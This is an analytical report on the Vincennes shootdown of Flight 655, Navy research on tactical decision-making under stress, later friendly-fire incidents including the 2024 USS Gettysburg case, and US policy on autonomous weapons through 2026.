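| The failure to check | Moderate for Rogers, weak for Golf Whiskey | Strong: the report fitted what they believed | Strong: no one had a clear duty to question it |
| The decision to fire | Strong: the aircraft was already within Maverick range | Moderate: the gunfight and warnings made an attack believable | Strong: Rogers depended on spoken reports |

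The false report of a descent is the hardest error to attribute to either expectation or lack of time. Expectation explains why the petty officer's mistake made the aircraft seem to be attacking, while confusing range with altitude explains the particular numbers he remembered. Both may have contributed.

Golf Whiskey's failure to check is easier to explain. He had enough time to read one number, so his trust in a colleague and his expectation of an attack explain it better than lack of time does.

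Lack of time mattered most in the decision to fire, because Rogers had less than a minute to decide and could not have investigated every doubt himself. A correct report that the aircraft was still climbing would have given him a reason to wait again, as he had at 20 miles, but he might have fired anyway because the aircraft was getting closer.

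## Navy experiments on decisions under stress after 1988

Fogarty could not say how far stress had caused the crew's mistakes, and he recommended that the Navy study the question. This led to Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that began in about 1990 and ran for some nine years. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored it at first, and the Office of Naval Research later. A Navy laboratory in San Diego worked mainly on displays, and another in Orlando mainly on training.

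*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the programme as a response to the Stark as well as the Vincennes. The captain of the Stark had held his fire because he did not think the approaching aircraft was a threat. A remedy for one of these mistakes could therefore make the other more likely, since a crew that learns to wait longer may avoid shooting down an airliner but lose its own ship.

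Most of the experiments used a simulator with six consoles modelled on an Aegis CIC. The scenarios put a ship close to a foreign coast in a time of tension but not war. Aircraft of uncertain origin approached, and some did not answer warnings.

### How officers identify an unknown aircraft

*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) drew on interviews with naval officers about real incidents. (Klein is the researcher who thought that expectation explained too much about the Vincennes.) Hutchins and colleagues summarise an analysis of 14 incidents in which researchers identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening. Officers reached about 87% of those judgements by matching what they saw to a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story to explain the evidence.

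The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do. Only 20 were meant to settle the incident, and the others were meant to gain information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position. Officers compared several options in 5% of the 80. The percentages depend on how analysts coded the officers' memories, and people may forget options they dismissed quickly. But officers compared options so rarely that a crew that recognised an "F-14" and moved straight to the planned response was probably deciding in the usual way.

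Later studies looked at the evidence officers use. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), report that Navy air-defence personnel used 18 cues in all, but typically 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The table lists the six most influential cues in order and applies them to Flight 655.

| Cue | What the evidence showed on 3 July | What the senior officers heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
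| Origin | Bandar Abbas, a shared airfield | The same |
| IFF | Mode III only | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Intelligence | F-14s at Bandar Abbas and a holiday warning | The same |
| Altitude | Climbing | Diving, according to the last reports |
| Nearness to an airway | Inside Amber 59 | Off its route |
| Radar signals | None detected | The same |

The officers were wrong about three of the six cues, and each mistake made the aircraft look more dangerous. The lack of radar signals, which led Rogers to wait at 20 miles, carried the least weight. The ranking comes from people who served a decade later and had presumably heard of the Vincennes, so the ship's crew may have weighed the cues differently.

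Participants in these studies first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft they were watching, then checked the cues against it. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched to another kind of aircraft when the data conflicted with that idea. Participants fitted the conflicting data into their existing idea, and in about 36% of such cases they explained why. This supports expectation as the reason the Vincennes crew kept the F-14 label after a civilian IFF reply. It gives less support to scenario fulfillment, because the participants read the data correctly and explained them away, whereas the petty officer on the Vincennes reported altitudes that were not on his display.

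The research also partly supports Admiral Crowe's view that the correct altitude would not have settled the matter. Hutchins and colleagues describe the usual rule of thumb that an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat, one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, and one in between is hard to classify. Flight 655 was in that middle range for roughly the last minute and a half before the launch, so its steady climb was better evidence than its altitude.

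### Mistakes with the existing displays

Before building anything new, the San Diego researchers measured how well experienced officers did with simulated versions of the Navy's existing displays. Six pairs of officers took part, one acting as captain and the other as tactical action officer. Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 important contacts plus background traffic.

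Analysts counted the errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. They found an average of 14, apparently per pair in each scenario, with a range of 9 to 22. The officers carried out only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Three naval experts agreed closely on which performances had the most errors.

Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare a defence once the aircraft was close enough to fire. The officers wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice, both times a Mirage fighter, and the analysts objected to the steps the officers had skipped, not necessarily to the shots. In the simulator, then, overloaded officers were much more likely to fail to defend the ship, as the Stark's crew had, than to engage an aircraft wrongly, as the Vincennes's crew had.

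Some of their slips nevertheless resembled those of 3 July. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track despite new information. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so people can evidently misremember a climb as a descent through ordinary failures of memory, without any fear of death. But the paper does not give the frequency of each slip, and these officers were handling many tracks, while the petty officer on the Vincennes was concentrating on one.

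### The prototype display

The researchers then built a prototype display that rearranged the ship's existing data for the captain and the tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that they mostly avoided "command" displays, which tell the user what to do, and preferred "status" displays, which show the reasons. Officers had told them that they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

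The main feature was a side view of the selected track, with distance from the ship along the bottom and altitude up the side. A line showed where the aircraft had been, and shapes marked the range of its weapons and the ship's. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line that rose steadily as the aircraft came closer.

The designers linked the altitude history directly to the Vincennes. Most of the other pairings in the table are inferences from what each feature did.

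| Feature | What it showed | Related problem on 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Track history | The aircraft's path, as altitude against distance | The false reports of a dive, and the possible confusion of range with altitude |
| Trend arrow, in the revised version | Whether the altitude was rising, steady or falling | Officers had to remember one reading and compare it with the next |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat label, and the assumptions behind it | The F-14 label survived a civilian IFF reply |
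| Response manager | Planned actions as bars on a scale of distance, with a pointer at the aircraft's position | The crew had not carried out Rogers's order to illuminate the aircraft |
| Priority list | The most urgent tracks, whichever one the officer had selected | Rogers's read-out stayed on the boats |
| Map, in the revised version | Past courses and air corridors | Golf Whiskey believed the aircraft had left its route |

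The basis for assessment would probably have been the most useful of these against the false F-14 report. A list drawn from the system's own data, which did not include the stray military reply, would have shown a civilian code, a climb and no fighter radar as evidence against a threat. It would also have shown what an officer had to assume to judge the aircraft a threat, such as that it carried a weapon it could use against a ship.

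The response manager could have done harm. Its bars marked the earliest and latest points at which each action would work against the type of target the crew thought it faced. With the track labeled as an F-14, the bars would have shown a busy captain that his time to fire was running out. None of the features dealt directly with reused track numbers, although an officer who selected 4474 by mistake would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away on the side view.

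An early version also had a panel of coloured squares comparing a track with typical threats and non-threats. Officers disliked the panel and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it.

### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested the early version with eight expert teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. All the scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

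An observer asked the officers at set times which tracks mattered most, and the researchers compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had warned, illuminated or defended against threatening tracks at the right time. The researchers also recorded and classified everything the teams said.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
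| Critical tracks identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and illuminations | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk about critical tracks | No significant difference |
| Pattern of who spoke to whom | No difference |

Observers checked once a minute and found officers looking at the prototype in 66% of the checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They had less need to ask one another about speed, altitude and IFF when they used it. That would have been valuable on the Vincennes, where a petty officer passed a wrong altitude to the captain by voice. Officers with the prototype also tended to ask more often which track an unclear order referred to, but this difference was not statistically significant.

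The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. For the exchanges of sensor data, the researchers report a t-value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the significance threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 paired comparisons, so the analysis apparently counted each of the eight teams twice. With one comparison per team, the threshold would have been 2.36, though the t-value would also have changed.

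A more serious limitation is that the results do not include how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, or wrongly decided to. The researchers would have needed that count to show that the prototype would prevent another shootdown like the Vincennes's, whereas better defence against imminent threats addresses the Stark's mistake. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this was only an opinion. The experiment also tested the whole prototype at once, so it cannot show whether the altitude history, the evidence list or something else made the difference.

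### Teaching officers to question an assessment

Other researchers tried to change how officers think, without changing their displays. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a course called STEP, for story, test, evaluate and plan. The paper is a chapter in the programme's main book, which Cannon-Bowers and Salas edited. An officer who suspects an attack first builds a full story of what would have to be true, including why this country would attack now, why it would choose this ship and this aircraft, and how the pilot found the target. The officer then compares the story with the facts, judges how many strained assumptions it needs, and prepares for the possibility that the story is wrong.

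To expose hidden assumptions, instructors asked an officer to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown his conclusion to be false even though all his evidence was true, and to explain how that could be. When he found an explanation, they told him that the crystal ball had ruled it out too and asked for another.

The method came from the interviews with naval officers. In one incident, a slow, low aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF. The anti-air warfare coordinator thought it might be a friendly aircraft whose pilot had forgotten to switch his transponder back on. He also tried four explanations for how an attacker could be flying so slowly, but found none convincing. So he held off and had the ship illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar, and its pilot at once switched on a friendly IFF code. Illuminating an airliner would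 not have worked, because airliners normally cannot detect such radar.

The course also taught officers to keep questioning an assessment only if the risk of delay was acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences and the situation was unusual. Cohen and colleagues noticed that less experienced officers used the official range of the enemy's weapon as their deadline, while more experienced ones considered the range at which this enemy had fired in the past. Rogers's concern about the Maverick's 13-mile range looks more like the rule based on official range.

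The researchers tested the course twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, 40 officers took 90 minutes of training, while a control group of 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, trained over two weeks. The researchers had no control group in Monterey and compared the same officers before and after the training.

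In both studies, the officers worked alone through a simulated scenario that stopped three times. At each stop they wrote down what they thought an aircraft intended, what evidence conflicted with a given view, what else might explain the aircraft's behaviour and what they would do.

| Measure | Newport: control group and trained group | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence found at each stop | 0.9 and 1.4 items | 1.6 and 2.6 items |
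| Explanations for that evidence | 0.40 and 0.68 (not significant) | 2.6 and 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments at each stop | 3.3 and 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Officers with a contingency plan for engagement | 6% and 13% | Not analysed |
| Agreement with an expert in one scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% (significant at one stop only) |
| Agreement in the other scenario | No change | No change |

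Training did not lower the officers' confidence in their assessments. The Newport scenario in which it improved agreement with the expert was the closest any of these experiments came to the Vincennes problem. An approaching aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. The untrained officers more often judged it hostile and tended to illuminate it or send fighters, whereas the trained officers tended to offer help. The training moved officers in the right direction, though the differences in action fell just short of statistical significance.

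The expert, however, was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, so "accuracy" meant agreement with their designer. The Monterey officers may also have improved partly through practice. Both tests removed much of the pressure that the programme was meant to study, because the officers could not fire and the scenario was paused while they thought. With a booklet on the desk, they could find a second explanation much more easily than they could in a gunfight while a colleague shouted altitudes.

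Another problem is that the course rewarded officers for explaining conflicting evidence. The Vincennes crew already had explanations for a civilian code and a silent radar. They needed the evaluation step, in which an officer notices how many such explanations his story requires. The researchers counted the explanations but did not directly measure whether officers abandoned a bad story when it required too many of them.

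### What reached ships and schools

The training was adopted more widely than the display. One part of it, Team Dimensional Training, taught crews to review their own teamwork after an exercise, including how they exchanged information and whether they backed one another up. A separate Navy programme later refined it for instructors aboard ships, according to *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris (1998) describe a self-paced computer trainer based on the original programme's findings, when smaller budgets and crews were pushing the Navy towards training at sea.

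The programme's last experiment was to combine the training and the display. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, and four teams had finished by the time the researchers wrote about it. Unlike in the tests of critical thinking, team members talked to one another while the scenario ran. Five other teams had used the display without the training in a pilot study, but no group had the training alone, so the design could not cleanly separate the two effects. The researchers also had trouble getting raters to agree on how well a team had performed, and had to redesign the scoring and retrain them.

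The display took longer to move from the laboratory into use. In 1996, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe had asked the Navy in 1988 to look into displaying this information. Officers who tried the prototype also found its method of ranking threats too simple. Liebhaber and Feher developed a replacement whose ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air-defence personnel. Agreement with officers is a modest standard for safety, because the program may make the same mistakes they do.

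In 2002 Liebhaber and Feher were still proposing guidelines for a threat display. They described a typical combat information center as having more than 20 consoles and as many as eight screen formats, and said sailors copied critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad.

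## Mistaken shootdowns and US firing policy from 2003 to 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with the Patriot, a ground-based missile system. The Patriot automated more of the engagement than the crew of the Vincennes had let Aegis automate. On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado bombers were returning to base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified the second as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

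According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF had probably not been working. A British board also criticised the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The system had misclassified the Tornado, but the crew made the decision to fire. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, and a short pause might have given the system time to correct its classification.

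On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The order would not have caused a launch in semi-automatic mode.

On 8 January 2020, a Revolutionary Guard missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after takeoff, firing twice and killing all 176 people aboard. The unit's crew, rather than a computer, decided to fire. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

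Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning the radar. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees made the departing airliner look like an aircraft approaching Tehran. The operator's message to his command centre did not get through. He fired without the required permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Guard commander had earlier said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, rejected the report as incomplete.

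### The Gettysburg and her strike group

The closest parallel to the Vincennes shootdown came in December 2024, when USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) is one of the fullest summaries of it.

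The Gettysburg was the air and missile defence commander for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was responsible for defending the group with missiles, while an officer aboard the carrier controlled its fighters. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, thinks this division of responsibility contributed to the accident because it worked only if the two ships coordinated closely.

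They had had little practice at this. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut the group's ten-day exercise before the deployment to two days. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. She joined it in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the accident.

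On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg's officers had not helped plan the attack. According to Shukla, her crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the fighters defending the ships. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the returning strike aircraft to defensive patrols and refuelling. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

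By 2151Z the strike aircraft had landed, but some defensive fighters, refuelling aircraft and an E-2D early-warning aircraft were still in the air. People aboard the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. This was perhaps the most dangerous mistake of the night, because any new contact would seem to be an enemy missile or drone.

### What IFF and the data links showed

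The Super Hornets carried Mode 5, a newer encrypted IFF mode, and Link 16, a data link on which friendly aircraft report their own positions. Either one should have shown the Gettysburg that they were friendly, but neither worked reliably on the ship.

Shukla reports an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the preceding week. Five more occurred in the last five hours. The crew reset the equipment each time without telling the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF. Link 16 was down from about 1800Z until just after 2100Z. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors describe old IFF replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with data from the group's shared radar network.

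Several other things went wrong at about the same time. The watch was changing in the combat information center. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The E-2D's radar had a fault. The two returning jets appeared on the Gettysburg's displays as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

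The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF had failed, so a missing reply seemed to be stronger evidence of an enemy than it was. Suppose, using invented rates, that working equipment gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles. Silence then multiplies the odds of an enemy by 100, because a missile is always silent and a friendly aircraft is silent only 1% of the time. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles the odds. This is why a report that the IFF was broken would have helped the crew more than another query.

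### The two launches

The Gettysburg detected the two jets at 2323Z. About a minute later, by Shukla's timeline, the crew radioed that they were engaging a track, and fired a Standard missile. Marine Corps Times puts the launches between 2325Z and 2326Z. The crew fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first.

The leading jet's crew were by then talking to the carrier's approach controllers. The jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, with its electronic warfare equipment off for landing. The crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them.

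The other jet was 5 miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Its crew had seen the first missile explode, and the pilot used his afterburners to try to outrun the second. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

If the radar measured the leading jet correctly, its height and speed were poor evidence that it was a sea-skimming missile. The computer would have ignored the jet under the invented doctrine statement against low-flying missiles, because it was too high and too slow.

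Mistaking the jet for a missile also made the situation seem more urgent. A missile at 550 knots covers 15 miles in 98 seconds, but a jet at 300 knots takes three minutes. An officer who assumed a missile's speed without checking the target's measured speed would have thought he had about half the time he actually had.

According to published accounts of the investigation, the captain, the tactical action officer and an anti-air warfare officer took part in the decision, and Hodges chose to fire in self-defence. The accounts do not name the Aegis mode in use, but a human decision fits manual or semi-automatic mode.

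### Who could have stopped the second missile

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act on his own unless a superior overrules him. This saves time but depends on the superior noticing a mistake quickly.

There were signs of one almost at once. At 2325Z a military lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, who should have intervened, gave no order to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also mentions calls to cease fire that the recipients ignored or did not hear.

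Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had to understand the mistake and contact the cruiser almost immediately, because the launches were only about 40 seconds apart. His continued silence was less excusable, because a third friendly aircraft was still at risk.

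The investigators also concluded that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the accident. This is hard to accept for the minute or two after 2323Z but much easier to defend for the preceding hours, when the crew could have reported the IFF failures and asked the carrier which aircraft were still flying. Such preparation is more important because Houthi fire had at times left American sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024).

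### Blame and repairs

The investigators blamed Hodges most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too much on the ship's technology.

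The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the duty to challenge a superior or colleague who seems to be making a mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame, writing that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and lack of proficiency.

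Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025 at the end of his tour, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" but refused to say what they were or whom they concerned, so outsiders cannot tell whether the consequences matched the findings.

The repairs are better documented. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident. They also announced 15 training initiatives. The Navy deserves credit for looking beyond one cruiser, but over 30 of its surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, so other ships may have had the same fault in combat.

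In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that military accidents often begin years earlier, when contractors develop software with little input from the people who will use it. His cases include both the Vincennes and the Patriot. He also objects to the usual definition of software failure, which excludes programs that meet their written requirements even when those requirements suit users badly.

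This usefully answers Fogarty's finding that Aegis had worked as designed in 1988. It explains less about the Gettysburg, whose IFF did not work as intended. Poor software may have caused the failures, but it did not stop the crew from reporting them.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg compared

| Point | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliner climbing after take-off | Navy jet descending to land |
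| False belief | An F-14 diving to attack | An anti-ship cruise missile |
| Assumption about other traffic | No airliner was due | All friendly aircraft had landed |
| The ship's data | Correct altitude and civilian code | Unreliable IFF; jets shown as "unknown" |
| Detection to first launch | About seven minutes | One to two minutes |
| Fighting | Gunboat battle still going on | Missile and drone attacks in the preceding hours |
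| Decision to fire | Captain | Captain |
| Outside check | Less consented without live track data | The group's staff saw friendly symbols but did not intervene in time |
| Preparation | Missed two exercises | Group exercise cut from ten days to two |
| Verdict on the captain | Prudent | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

In both cases, a crew expecting an attack misidentified an aircraft, and the captain fired because of that mistake. The Vincennes crew might have caught the error by rechecking the aircraft's altitude, and the Gettysburg crew by asking the carrier who was still in the air, but neither did.

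But the crews misused their computers in opposite ways. Golf Whiskey trusted his colleagues and neglected accurate data on his own console, while the Gettysburg's crew trusted a picture that was missing the aircraft's identity. Telling sailors to rely more on the system, which would have been good advice in 1988, would therefore have been bad advice in 2024. Sailors needed to know which of its data were reliable, and the Gettysburg's incoming watch didn't know this.

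The comparison also weakens the argument that mistaken shootdowns generally result from a lack of data. Sensors and data links improved greatly after 1988, and aircraft from the same force could now broadcast their exact identity and position. This made mistakes less likely when these systems worked, but it also made a missing signal more suspicious.

The two captains faced different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers only on information that Rogers had used. The later investigators judged Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available", even though they accepted that his awareness of it was poor. By that standard, the correct altitude on Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers.

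Hodges, however, had much less time than Rogers and less accurate information from his equipment, so the harsher verdict does not mean his mistake was worse. The Navy may have become less willing to excuse a captain for what his crew failed to tell him.

### US policy on weapons that fire by themselves

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Aegis fits this definition in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

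Both versions of the directive require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve every shot, and it allows a captain to exercise that judgement in advance through the rules he activates.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons under human supervision from this review, including those for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers two uses:

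- defending a fixed installation with people in it, such as a base
- defending a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft from aboard it

The 2012 version did not allow such weapons to select people as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, such as missiles and vehicles, and extends it to weapons defending remotely piloted or autonomous craft.

The earlier calculations for fast missiles and large salvos support this exemption. It applies less clearly when a cruiser protects a carrier several miles away, because the cruiser is then defending more than the platform that carries the weapon. A supporter of automatic fire could answer that the carrier faces the same missiles and has just as little time.

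The review would not have caught either Aegis mistake, because people chose the targets on both ships and the directive does not require senior review of weapons that engage only targets a person has chosen. The directive's display requirements are more relevant, since they say operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and turn its functions on and off by clear procedures. A warning that IFF had failed, placed where the Gettysburg's new watch could not miss it, would have made the system's status clearer than adding another person to the firing chain would have.

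The directive also calls for realistic testing and for training in what a system can and cannot do. These requirements apply well before a captain decides whether to shoot. The Gettysburg's experience suggests that they are the easiest to neglect, because a ship can deploy on time after a shortened exercise and with equipment that works only intermittently.

### Aegis ships in the war with Iran

The Red Sea fighting tested Aegis in combat for an unusually long time. According to Janes, engineers in the United States worked with the ships' operators to adjust radars and other Aegis equipment in real time for local conditions and for attacks that combined different weapons. This is a faster way to correct a system than the studies Fogarty recommended in 1988, but it did not fix the IFF fault before the Gettysburg fired.

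War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 and brought Aegis ships back into combat around the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance, a newer ship than the Spruance of 1988, destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment. The destroyer also led a group of warships probing near the strait, helped enforce a blockade, disabled the cargo ship Touska and fired dozens of cruise missiles at targets in Iran. Another Aegis destroyer, USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026).

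In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that its ballistic missiles had struck two American destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). US Central Command denied the claim the next day, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026).

Drones make the choice of firing mode harder than it was in 1988. A drone flying at 100 knots takes nine minutes to cover 15 miles, so a crew facing one drone has plenty of time to identify it and doesn't need automatic fire. Several dozen drones could overwhelm the crew, but an automatic-fire rule that covers targets flying at 100 knots could also cover helicopters and light aircraft.

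The known cases of mistaken fire in this war involved fighters, not Aegis ships. On 1 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Initial reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. In June, Iranian state television interviewed men who said they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5s into the area to attack an American base. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* presents this as the pilots' claim.

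On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. The United States at first suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile. Iran's military denied responsibility and said that another F-16 had fired the missile (Lee, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz Due To Friendly Fire*, 2026). Two days later Central Command gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", without specifying the type. According to the command, the Revolutionary Guard had just launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces (PBS News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026).

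The first American explanation could have led to retaliation for an attack that Iran had not made. Central Command corrected it within two days, whereas in 1988 the Pentagon took more than six weeks to withdraw its claim that Flight 655 had been diving towards the Vincennes.
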